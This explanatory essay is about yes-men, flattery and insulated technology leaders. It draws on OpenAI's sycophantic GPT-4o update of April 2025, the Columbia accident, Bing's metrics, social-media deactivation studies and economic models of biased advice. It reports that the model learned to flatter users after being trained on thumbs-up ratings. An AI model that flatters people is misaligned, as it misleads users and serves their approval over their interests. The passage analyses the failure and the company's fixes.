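# Yes-men, insulated technology leaders and decisions to deploy AI

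## What does it mean for a technology leader to be insulated from the people affected?

The people who run large technology companies set the goals of their platforms and AI products and decide when to release new versions to the public. They learn about the effects mostly from subordinates, advisers and statistics. The *yes-man effect* is the tendency of subordinates and advisers to report what they think a leader already believes or wants to hear. A decision-maker is *insulated* when they neither hear reliably from the people a decision affects nor face consequences when it harms those people. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

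"Affected people" is a wider group than customers. It includes users and anyone who bears a product's effects without using it, such as a teenager whose classmates are all on an app, a worker whose employer has bought an AI tool, or a family living beside a data centre.

### From a click to the boardroom

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It found that the new version flattered users and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes the steps that led to the decision to release the update.

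The chain starts with people using the product while software logs what they do. Some ChatGPT users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Such a click is a *proxy metric*, something easy to measure that stands in for what the company wants, in this case a useful answer. It records whether the person liked the reply, but not why, or what happened if they acted on the advice a week later. With the April update, OpenAI also began using these clicks to train the model, so the training could miss the same things. The proxy became part of the *objective*, the quantity that a model's training (or, on a social platform, the ranking system) tries to increase.

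Teams then condense the evidence. OpenAI's staff ran the new model through fixed sets of test questions, which the company treats "as a proxy for how useful our model is". Experienced colleagues chatted with it to get a feel for its behaviour. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are aggregate figures, and an average can rise while a small group of users fares much worse.

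Managers carry the summary upward, and it tends to shrink at each level. A leader can miss a serious risk this way even when nobody lies or flatters. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces a slide on which engineers summarised their estimate of the damage. The slide's title included the word "conservatism", which suggests a margin of safety. The engineers noted only at the bottom that the foam was 640 times larger than the objects their damage model was based on (later analysis made it 400 times). The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

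The evidence that reached OpenAI's leaders was mixed. The test scores and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers sensed that the model was "slightly off". They had not explicitly flagged flattery as the problem. The company went with the test results over the testers' hunch, and later called that the wrong decision. In its account, the company says only that "we" made the decision and doesn't name an individual.

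A board may or may not review a decision like this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for its gravest risks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself). Staff write a report on the model, a Safety Advisory Group reads it and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may also decide without the group. A committee of the board "can review" decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. But under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the directors get much of their information from the people they oversee. Smaller updates may receive less review. The framework covers incremental updates only when a model's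 capability jumps unexpectedly, and OpenAI mentions neither the advisory group nor the board in its account of the April launch.

### Insulation without yes-men

The yes-man effect can enter this chain only where a person chooses what to pass on: the team's summary, the manager's slide, the advisory group's recommendation. Those people may have strong incentives to agree with the boss. Part of the appeal of A/B tests is that software counts clicks the same way whatever result the boss wants. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft had improved the metrics they were meant to improve. A leader is therefore often right to trust an experiment over a colleague's enthusiasm or unease.

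That protection lasts only as long as the metric is a good one. Among the long-term goals of the executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. Queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked relevant by comparison. To see what had happened, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into its factors:

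queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A better search engine should bring people back more often, which raises sessions per user. It should also let them finish sooner, which lowers queries per session, though that drop is a good sign only if they found what they came for. The bug raised queries per session, so the total looked like success. The Bing team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure of success. The experimenters can't test whether a better product attracts more users, because they fix the size of each group in advance, so they have to assume that it does.

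Nobody at Microsoft had to flatter anyone to produce those figures, but an executive who saw only them would have been insulated from the users. A leader can also have yes-men without being insulated. A restaurant owner with fawning staff can still see the empty tables, and loses money on them. By this standard, OpenAI was not badly insulated from its users in April 2025. It finished the release on a Friday, knew from usage and user feedback by Sunday that something was wrong, and started a full rollback on Monday.

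### People who leave no trace in the data

An A/B test assigns users to groups, so it leaves out anyone without an account. It can also miss harm to users. If a product hurts people because everyone around them uses it, both groups experience that harm, so it doesn't show up as a difference between them.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure harm of this kind. In 2023 they ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked how much money a student would need to deactivate the account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then offered a choice in which all participating students at the same university, including the respondent, would deactivate together. 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram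 users were willing to pay for this. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 and Instagram users $6.

A person gets u(1, X) from using a free product when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) from staying off it. Economists usually measure the benefit to a user as u(1, X) − u(0, X), the gain over being the only person who abstains. The benefit to a user from the product existing is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), where u(0, 0) is life without the product and counts as zero. If abstaining alone is unpleasant, u(0, X) is negative and the usual measure overstates the benefit of the product existing. With the TikTok averages, the benefit to a user is $55 by the usual measure and −$24 by the broader one, which implies that being left out costs about $79.

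The sample was not representative. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were over-represented. Respondents also saw only about a 45% chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen. I would not apply the study's percentages to all users. The gap between the two measures looks more reliable, because Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, where missing out should matter less. The value of those apps stayed positive even when everyone would give them up together.

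A company reading its own logs counts a student who opens an app every day as an engaged user, even if the student wishes the app did not exist. People without accounts do not appear in the logs, and they have no subscription to cancel or thumbs-down to click. An earlier version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* found that these non-users would pay $67 to have others deactivate TikTok and $39 to have them deactivate Instagram.

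Formal risk procedures may also miss harm to people who do not use a company's products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, concentrates on severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. A small harm spread over millions of people does not fit that description well. The company's separate plan for safety incidents is broader and accepts reports through outside forms, regulators and the press. A non-user's complaint would most likely have to come in by one of those routes.

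### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two things that unhappy customers can do. They can leave (*exit*), for example by cancelling an account, or they can try to get the thing changed (*voice*), for example by writing a letter of complaint. Exit gets the firm's attention because it costs the firm money, but it carries little information. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman's book, points out that a departure may not reveal what displeased the customer, whereas voice is "rich in information".

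Exit is weaker still on a dominant platform, because few people leave a place where their friends or work are. Students wanted to be paid $55 to leave TikTok if they had to leave alone. An owner who takes low departure rates as a sign of satisfaction is misreading them. The people who do leave may be the most demanding, and management hears fewer complaints once they are gone. Hirschman saw the same danger in public schools, where officials might be glad to see complaining parents move their children elsewhere.

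*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which customers are more likely to complain when a market is concentrated, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. If that carries over to technology platforms, dominant ones receive plenty of complaints. But complaints arrive at the bottom of the organization, as support tickets or posts, and someone has to decide that they belong in the summary that leaders read. People who do not use the product depend entirely on this process, because they can complain but cannot leave.

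### Unheard, overruled or mismeasured

After a product has hurt people, outsiders can see that the company released it and that the leader did not stop it, but they often can't tell why. A warning may never have reached the leader, the leader may have heard it and disagreed, or the metrics may have looked good. The *Columbia* accident involved all three, and its investigators had access to internal e-mails, slides and meeting records, which show what kind of evidence can distinguish between them.

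Foam had struck the shuttle on an earlier flight, and nobody brought it up at the review that cleared *Columbia* to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how weak warning signs drop out of memos and presentations as information moves up an organization. To show that a warning didn't reach a leader, an investigator has to find it in messages from people lower down and confirm that it is missing from the slides and minutes of the meeting the leader attended. The remedy is to give people a way to send warnings past the managers in between, or to put the leader in direct contact with the people affected.

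While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the possible damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that could have proved it. During the same flight, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning that had let the shuttle keep flying after the earlier strike, and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. The e-mail shows that the manager knew at the time that the reasoning was weak. Better reporting does not help when a leader already has the information. Someone with the authority to say no might help, or a rule that the people who want to go ahead must first show that it is safe.

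An overruled warning does not prove that the leader was reckless, though. In a large company somebody has probably objected to most launches, so a fair judgment has to take into account similar objections made before launches where nothing went wrong. It also matters how specific the warning was, who gave it and how the leader replied, so meeting notes are more useful than just knowing that someone objected.

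The damage model was a failure of measurement because engineers applied it to an object hundreds of times larger than anything in its test data. The evidence for a case like this is the test results and a record of what the tests covered. If the harm lies outside what anyone measured, and internal messages from before the launch show no alarm, then the problem was probably the metrics. A braver staff or a stronger board would have seen the same reassuring numbers. The remedy is to measure something else, including effects on people who are not users.

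Real cases combine these problems, so they need a combination of remedies. In April 2025, OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it gave good numbers more weight than a vague warning. In response, it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good.

Outsiders judging a technology company seldom have the kind of internal records that the *Columbia* investigators had. Unless a lawsuit, a regulator or a leak reveals the company's records, they have only its own account. "The data looked fine" is the most forgivable explanation a leader can give, so a leader who ignored a clear warning has good reason to give it too. Without the test results and internal messages, outsiders should give that explanation little weight.

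## Why do subordinates tell the boss what the boss already believes?

A boss who wants the truth can still end up with yes-men. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) gave an economic model in which this happens even if the boss isn't vain and the staff aren't timid. It happens when the boss has little except their own opinion to judge the quality of someone's work against.

### Pay that depends on agreement

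Suppose a company needs to estimate an unknown number, such as how many people a new product will harm. An analyst studies the question, and the more effort they put in, the smaller their error. The boss has their own, rougher estimate. The boss can't observe the analyst's effort, and nobody will learn the true number in time to base the analyst's pay on it. The company can therefore base pay only on how close the analyst's report comes to the boss's estimate.

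Paying an analyst for matching the boss's own estimate works well if the analyst doesn't know what that estimate is. Call the analyst's estimate w and the boss's b. Suppose, for illustration, that w has a variance (average squared error) of 1 after careful work, that b has a variance of 4, and that the two errors are independent. Suppose also that neither person knew anything about the number beforehand (a flat prior), and that pay falls in proportion to the squared gap between the report and b. The analyst's best guess at b is then w, so reporting w honestly earns the most on average. The expected squared gap is 1 + 4 = 5, and sloppier work with a variance of 3 would widen it to 7, so the analyst also has good reason to work hard.

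The boss gains a lot from an honest report. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over its variance:

combined estimate = 0.8w + 0.2b

variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

Now suppose the analyst finds out exactly what the boss thinks. The analyst can then repeat b, which closes the gap and earns full pay for no work. The company is left with only the boss's own estimate, which has a variance of 4, five times as much as before. A boss who doesn't notice the repetition will take the agreement as independent confirmation and believe the variance is 0.8.

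Often the analyst has only a hint of the boss's view, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. Let the hint h equal b plus an independent error with a variance of 5. The hint is then exactly as good a guide to what the boss thinks as the analyst's own work, so the analyst does best by reporting the value halfway between w and h. A boss who understands this can correct for some of the shading, but can't tell how much of the report reflects the evidence and how much reflects a wrong guess about b. Even after the best possible correction, the variance is 2.4, three times what it would be if the analyst reported honestly. The hint also makes careful work less rewarding, because a small reduction in the analyst's error narrows the expected gap only a quarter as much as it would without the hint.

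The company could stop paying for agreement. An analyst on a flat salary gains nothing by shading the report, but has no financial reason to work hard either. Prendergast showed that companies may still do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. In the example, an honest but less careful report is better than the shaded one as long as its variance is below 6. A smaller bonus may also help if the analyst dislikes misleading people, because that dislike then matters more relative to the money.

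Prendergast also concluded that the urge to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. The example suggests one reason, which is that a boss with yes-men is right to trust them less, so each decision depends more on the boss's own opinion. The boss should give their own estimate 20% of the weight when reports are honest, but 60% when reports are shaded by the hint.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that companies have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. In a simple version for the example, the analyst would state two numbers, w and h. The boss would use both to calculate the best guess at b, then pay the analyst according to how accurate that guess was. Since the boss's formula already does the shading,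 the analyst would gain nothing by doing it too.

So the conflict is avoidable in theory, but the analyst would have to write down what they had heard about the boss's opinion, and the boss would have to know how accurate each number was. Promotions probably don't work this way. Most people's careers depend on the general impression they make on someone senior, which is much closer to Prendergast's set-up.

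### Bosses who announce their opinions

In the model, a boss should keep their opinion secret until the reports are in and stop the analysts from comparing notes. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, that bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear and encourage their staff to talk to each other. Doing so would defeat their purpose if they wanted independent estimates.

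Hanson suggests that bosses may need to signal dominance by showing that their subordinates fully support them. He also points out that most bosses have bosses, who likewise judge them by comparing opinions. A manager looks foolish if the whole team disagrees with them, so the manager makes sure the team knows what to think. Doing this openly would look bad, so the manager asks for dissent in public and quietly suppresses it. The manager's superiors have little reason to expose this, since they may have hired or promoted the manager. Even a chief executive has to impress investors, customers and suppliers.

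Hanson doesn't test either explanation. One reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in the places they had worked, and guessed that this was more common in engineering, where engineers want to look smarter than managers. That is only an anecdote, but also a reason not to assume that every technology company is full of yes-men.

A boss may also speak first for a more innocent reason, which is to save the worker effort. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes a manager who can spare the worker from rediscovering what the manager already knows. But once told, the worker has less reason to investigate, because their own findings are less likely to change the outcome. The manager should share the information if it makes the worker's job much easier, and otherwise may do better to pretend to have none. Because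 workers expect this pretence, they hold back some effort even when a manager honestly claims to know nothing. Managers would therefore often be better off if they could commit in advance to being open.

The worker in this model gains if the project goes ahead, which happens only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, so flattering the manager would not help. A leader who opens a meeting with their own view probably does less damage when people's rewards depend on whether the product works than when they depend on the leader's opinion of them.

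Subordinates also agree with bosses about things that have nothing to do with the work. Psychologists call behaviour meant to win favour *ingratiation*. One form of it is *opinion conformity*, expressing more agreement with someone than one feels. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested it in a laboratory in Lyon with 500 students, 125 as managers and 375 as workers. Everyone first rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants from 1 to 100. Three workers then answered quiz questions, and their manager awarded them points worth money, 10 to one worker and 5 to each of the others.

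In one version of the experiment, workers learned the manager's opinion on one of the four topics and could change their own before the manager saw it. Workers whose opinion differed from the manager's moved towards it in 56.6% of cases. Some people may like to fit in, so Robin and colleagues ran another version in which a random draw decided the payments and workers had nothing to gain by agreeing. In that version, the figure was 31.6%. The difference of 25 percentage points is a rough measure of how much of the agreement was strategic.

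Conforming often helped the workers. Most managers rewarded good quiz scores, but having opinions close to the manager's also helped, though less when managers knew that workers could change their answers. Workers who did badly on the quiz conformed more, and workers conformed less when they lost a point for changing an opinion. Paying managers according to the workers' scores made managers care more about performance, but the workers conformed as much as before. The participants were students dealing with strangers for little more than an hour, so the percentages may not carry over to an office. Colleagues who work together for years have more to gain from pleasing a boss, but the boss also has more chances to notice what they are doing.

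### Does the market punish yes-men?

Block (2001) argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (*Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*) that yes-men are mainly a problem of government. In his view, a company that relies on them loses money and tends to go bankrupt, whereas a government agency faces little or no such pressure.

This is persuasive for a company whose customers can see what they are getting and easily go elsewhere. But competition only eliminates companies that do worse than their rivals. If every company has to judge its staff by their bosses' impressions, they are all worse off, but none goes bankrupt because of it. The companies in Prendergast's model choose the best contract available and still get distorted reports.

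Block's argument also depends on customers leaving and on owners being able to act when they do. But people may stay on a dominant social platform even when they wish it didn't exist, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok. If the founder also holds most of the votes, unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't replace the founder. Such a company, rather like Block's government agency, can be wrong for years before it runs out of money.

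Competition does not help people who were never customers. A company that hears nothing from the neighbours of its data centre may have lower costs than one that listens to them.

*The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure* (Cummins and Nyman, 2002) models companies that know more than their customers about what is good for the customers. If a company knows only a little more, strong competition forces it to do what customers believe is best, even when it knows better. A chatbot company might similarly keep a flattering model that it knows is worse for its users, for fear that they would prefer a rival's. Competition may therefore reduce flattery inside a company but encourage the company to flatter its customers.

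### Bad news on the way up

Prendergast's analyst sends a report, but often the important question is whether a subordinate will mention a problem at all. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study a worker who gets an early sign of whether a project will succeed. They show that the boss can get this warning without paying extra only if the boss won't act on it to change the outcome. Take a team that gets a bonus for a successful launch. If it reports a danger and the boss cancels the launch, the team loses the bonus, so it has a reason to keep quiet. The boss could promise to pay the bonus anyway, but that would weaken the team's reason to build a good product. The boss therefore has to give something up to get a warning that could change the decision, and a leader who has never done so probably isn't getting many such warnings.

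Advisers who want nearly the same things as the boss may still slant their advice. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows more than the boss about several projects and agrees with the boss about their value, but gives no weight to what the boss could gain by rejecting them all. The adviser then tends to recommend whichever project looks better to the boss, even when both of them would be better off with another. For example, a safety team that believes the product needs a redesign might instead propose a modest filter that the boss will probably approve. The boss would hear a sincere request for more safety without learning that the team wanted a redesign.

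Other people say nothing, which researchers call *employee silence*. *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, traces it partly to managers who fear criticism and believe that they know best. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, and some expected that speaking up would make no difference. The result suggests that the experience is common, but the sample is small, and the 85% doesn't measure how often people keep quiet.

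In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied beliefs about speaking up, using interviews with nearly 200 people at a large high-tech company and three further studies of working adults. Many of the people interviewed followed unwritten rules, such as not embarrassing the boss in public, not going over the boss's head, and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. In the surveys, people who held such beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other features of the person and the workplace. A leader who sincerely invites criticism may still not get much, because staff bring these rules from earlier jobs.

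The rule about solid data is especially harmful when a danger is new, because the people who notice it early often lack such data. The engineers who worried about *Columbia* had no pictures of the damage, and the testers who found OpenAI's model "slightly off" had only a feeling.

Small losses add up when a message has to pass through several managers. If each manager passes on a share p of the bad news, and there are n managers in the chain, the share that arrives is pⁿ. With five managers who each pass on 80%, it is

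0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If five managers in a chain each pass on 80% of the bad news they receive, two thirds of it never reaches the leader, though none of them has done anything outrageous. If all the good news gets through, a leader who should see 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable findings sees 100 favourable and 33 unfavourable, so three quarters of what the leader hears is good. If each of the five passed on 90% of the bad news, 59% would reach the leader. With only three managers, each passing on 80%, 51% would.

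The percentages in this calculation are invented, and it assumes that each manager decides independently and treats all bad news alike. In reality, managers may be more likely to pass on an alarming message, and five managers who all know that the leader loves a project may all withhold the same bad news about it. I would use the calculation only to show that a long chain of managers can lose most of the bad news even if each one is fairly honest.

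Many companies discourage the obvious remedy, which is to let people go over their manager's head. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) gives a reason why discouraging it could make sense. In the paper's model, a manager who reports to a top boss hires a worker. A capable worker makes the team more likely to succeed, but may also show the top boss that they are better than the manager and take the manager's job. A weak manager may therefore prefer to hire someone less capable.

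Suppose a weak manager's project succeeds 60% of the time with a capable worker and 30% of the time with a poor one. Let φ be the chance that a capable worker's message gets through to the top. A weak manager keeps the job only if the project succeeds and no such message arrives:

chance of keeping the job with a capable worker = (1 − φ) × 60%

chance of keeping the job with a poor worker = 30%

Once φ exceeds one half, the manager is safer with the poor worker. Friebel and Raith show that a completely closed channel is better than a completely open one, leaving aside any other benefits of openness, if the top boss has no control over whom the manager hires and the future is worth no more than the present. They also cite a survey of 305 companies, only 9% of which let staff help appraise their managers, and quote management writers who warn that supervisors may take revenge for bad ratings.

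This is a serious argument against a completely open door, but it concerns a channel for exposing bad managers. In the model, the other benefits of openness are a separate quantity, and the larger they are, the more open the company should be. Early warning of danger is a very large benefit when a product could hurt many people. The top boss can also reduce the harm from an open door by supervising hiring more closely. Limiting the channel to concerns about products might reassure managers, but only a little, since a warning about a product often reflects badly on whoever runs it.

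### Agreement without flattery

Everyone around a leader can sincerely agree with them. Van den Steen (2001), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, imagines a software company when the Internet was about to take off. The chief executive is a true believer, and one of the product managers thinks the Internet is a fad. They disagree even though neither has private information, and the chief executive has the final say on every release. Employees in the model put effort into projects they think will succeed, and earn more if the boss approves a project and it works. Those who share the boss's belief get approval more easily, so they work harder and are more satisfied. Those who disagree become discouraged, and people looking for a job prefer a company whose boss shares their beliefs. This sorting becomes stronger as the boss's belief does.

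Sharing the boss's beliefs can be good for business. Van den Steen finds that, under fairly weak conditions, a board should choose a manager with stronger beliefs than its own, because shared conviction motivates people. But a company where everyone makes the same bet can do very well or very badly, so both the best and the worst companies in a market will tend to have such leaders. Anyone who studies only the successful companies will overrate these leaders. A famous founder's past success is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

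Van den Steen's later paper, *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010), finds that shared beliefs also come from how companies select staff and from what employees learn together under a manager's direction. These beliefs are stronger among more important employees and in older, more successful firms, and they survive staff turnover. The leader of a successful company may therefore be hearing from the people most likely to share the leader's blind spots.

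Honest advisers with the same blind spots are worth less than their number suggests. If n advisers each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the average of their estimates has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If each adviser's estimate has a variance of 1, averaging ten independent estimates reduces the variance to 0.1. If the estimates have a correlation of one half, the variance of the average is 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.5 from two independent advisers.

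People can also talk themselves into agreement after they join. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who would rather not think about bad news because dread is unpleasant. Denial spreads when one person's denial harms the others. If your colleagues ignore a danger and make your future worse, the truth becomes more painful to face, so you have more reason to ignore it too.

Encouraging subordinates to speak freely won't help much here, because they already say what they think. The leader would have to bring in people who disagree and keep them. That is difficult in Van den Steen's model, because the boss rejects more of their projects, so they have reason to leave for a company whose boss agrees with them.

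## Does flattery make leaders decide worse?

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) surveyed the heads of large American companies and the people around them, then followed the companies for several years. Chief executives who received more flattery had a more inflated view of their own judgement and were less likely to change course when their companies did badly.

### Counting compliments

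Park and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,350 public US companies with sales above $100 million, leaving out chief executives with less than a year in the job. In January 2001 they sent each chief executive a questionnaire, and 572 (42%) answered. They also wrote to 7,683 outside directors and senior managers who might have flattered those 572, and 3,135 replied. The directors sat on a board with one of the chief executives, and the managers had recently been in touch with one. The final sample was the 451 chief executives who stayed at least three more years and whose outside directors had answered later questions about turnover.

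In the questionnaire, colleagues reported how often they had flattered the chief executive over the past twelve months. On average, each had paid the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment about their insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times, and had agreed with a strategic view they did not fully share 3.31 times. Each chief executive had about 13 potential flatterers. If they all behaved like the average respondent, a chief executive heard nearly one exaggerated compliment a week. The colleagues' answers closely matched the chief executives' own counts of the compliments they had received, which suggests that the colleagues were not hiding much of their flattery.

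To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues asked chief executives to compare their strategic judgement and leadership with those of their peers, on a six-point scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The executives' own colleagues rated them on the same scale.

overconfidence = chief executive's self-rating − colleagues' average rating

A chief executive who chose 5 when colleagues averaged 4 would score 1. Most previous research finds that people overrate themselves, and these chief executives did too.

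Park and colleagues measured strategic change by how much a company's accounts changed over the next two years. Their measure combined spending on advertising, research and overheads (each as a share of sales), investment in plant and equipment, debt relative to equity, and how far the company had diversified its products. They judged performance by share returns, profitability and market value, each relative to other companies in the same industry.

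### What went with flattery

The correlations between these measures are the simplest guide to the size of the effects. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flattery and the chief executive's social status | 0.31 |
| Flattery and colleagues' real opinion of the chief executive's ability | −0.03 |
| Flattery and overconfidence | 0.24 |
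| Overconfidence and later strategic change | −0.26 |
| Flattery and later strategic change | −0.29 |

Colleagues flattered chief executives who had prestigious board seats, degrees and club memberships, particularly when they had fewer of these themselves. The flattery had almost nothing to do with how good they thought the chief executive was, so leaders could learn very little about their own ability from how much praise they received.

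Flattery has real but modest links with overconfidence and strategy. A chief executive who received one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people are spread around the average) more flattery than average would typically be about a quarter of a standard deviation more overconfident. Flattery accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in overconfidence.

Park and colleagues focused on companies that were doing worse than their competitors. Poor results usually push a chief executive to change strategy. In their statistical model, overconfidence weakened that push, and the companies that changed less went on to perform worse.

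Some of these chief executives then lost their jobs. At companies performing at least one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the chief executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%. This figure applies only to these struggling companies, and it is a relative increase. If 10% of their chief executives would otherwise have been dismissed, the share would rise to about 16%.

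For shareholders, dismissal is a correction, though a late one, and a founder who holds most of the votes is largely protected from it.

### The flattered chief executives had heard the bad news

Park and colleagues found that flattered chief executives received as much negative information from coworkers as other chief executives did, which counts against the obvious explanation that flatterers hide problems. The study asked how often coworkers had given the chief executive negative information about the company's performance, its competitors, how it was carrying out its strategy, and what outsiders thought of its leadership.

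In these companies, flattery seems to have changed how leaders interpreted bad news. A chief executive who is sure of the strategy can hear a warning, disagree with it, and blame poor results on the economy or on managers who carried the strategy out badly. However, the study measured only how often colleagues passed on bad news, not how bluntly. It also surveyed people near the top, so it could not detect warnings that never reached them.

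To explain why experienced executives don't see through the praise, Park and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people easily spot flattery aimed at someone else but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at them. People also tend to believe a compliment more if they have heard it from several others, which is a mistake when all of those others want the same favour. Skilled flatterers make their praise harder to recognise, for example by presenting a compliment as a request for advice. At companies with poor results, skilful flattery was more strongly linked to sticking to the strategy than clumsy flattery was.

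Praise can mislead without containing a false statement. One manager told the researchers about complimenting a chief executive on leading a company through a difficult period. The compliment left out the industry's improving conditions, which might have been the main reason for the recovery.

*Warning to CEOs*, an article by Boyer from the business school where Stern worked, describes the flatterers as subordinates and repeats Stern's advice to consult people who don't depend on the leader for their jobs. But subordinates were only a small part of the group in the study, and the results held without them. Most of the flatterers were directors and managers at other companies. They didn't depend on the leader for their jobs, but they had other things to gain, such as a recommendation for a seat on another board. A leader looking for candid advice should therefore ask what an adviser wants,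 as well as who pays their salary. This matters in the technology industry, where a founder's friends may also be investors, or hope that the founder will invest in them.

The study gives some support for consulting a wider range of advisers. Chief executives who more often sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends, or who had different professional backgrounds, changed strategy more.

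### Other explanations

Nobody assigned these chief executives to receive more or less flattery, so something else might explain the results. Park and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The findings held after the researchers controlled for earlier flattery, press coverage, an indirect measure of narcissism and, for the 313 chief executives with suitable data, earlier overconfidence. High-status chief executives also did not seek out low-status people, as they might have done if they wanted to be flattered.

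A chief executive's stubbornness could explain both the flattery and the reluctance to change strategy, and this possibility is harder to exclude. Colleagues may agree with a chief executive who is visibly committed to a strategy because they can see that arguing is pointless. The same commitment would make a change of strategy less likely.

The correlations also raise a question about how flattery works. If it affected strategy only by making chief executives overconfident, and the measures were perfect, the correlation between flattery and strategic change should be about

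0.24 × (−0.26) ≈ −0.06

The actual figure is −0.29, nearly five times as large. Part of the difference may arise because a survey measures overconfidence imperfectly and because these simple correlations combine struggling companies with successful ones. But flattery could also affect decisions in ways other than through overconfidence. For example, a chief executive may be embarrassed to abandon a plan that influential friends have praised, even after losing faith in it.

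The study measured overconfidence as the gap between chief executives' ratings of themselves and the ratings their colleagues gave them, but those colleagues were also the flatterers. A chief executive might be right about their own ability and the colleagues wrong. Or people who flatter might come to resent the chief executive and rate them lower, which would widen the gap without any change in the chief executive's confidence. The data do not fit the second explanation well, because people who flattered more did not give noticeably lower ratings. The difference came mainly from how highly the chief executives rated themselves.

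Park and colleagues measured changes in budgets, debt and product range, and whether the company's finances improved. They did not look at product safety or harm to users, which is the study's most important limitation for judging AI companies. Their theory begins with poor financial results that should have prompted a rethink, but a harmful product may produce excellent financial results. A leader who dismisses bad financial news seems likely to dismiss news of harm too, but the study doesn't test this.

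### What flatterers say elsewhere

Some managers resent the chief executives they flatter. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* describes a study in which Gareth Keeves, Westphal and Michael McDonald surveyed more than 3,800 senior managers and their chief executives over three years. Managers who flattered their chief executive more were also more likely to admit criticising that executive to journalists. Westphal's explanation is that people find flattery demeaning and blame the person they flatter. A two-point rise in resentment was associated with about twice as much criticism.

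The criticism was usually mild, such as faint praise or a suggestion that the credit belonged to someone else. The results rely on managers' memories of what they told reporters, but the researchers also examined later news articles and found more negative coverage of the chief executives managers said they had criticised. White male managers were particularly resentful when the chief executive was a woman or belonged to a racial minority.

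A leader may therefore hear admiration in a meeting and read an unflattering account of the same decision in the press. Agreement inside the company is a poor reason to dismiss the article, since some of the people who express it may have been the reporter's sources. But not everything a resentful manager tells a reporter is necessarily true.

Flattery can also damage a leader's standing with people who see it happen. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total. Observers who saw a leader do a favour for a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. This affected how competent and warm the leader seemed, how committed people felt to the leader, and how fair they thought the organisation was. The damage depended on the kind of flattery, who lost out because of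 the favour, and whether the leader seemed aware of the flatterer's motives.

Rogers and colleagues studied the leader's reputation, and a leader who looks naive may still decide well. But that reputation affects how employees behave. An engineer who sees a flatterer promoted may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about an unwelcome finding.

### Flattery from a chatbot

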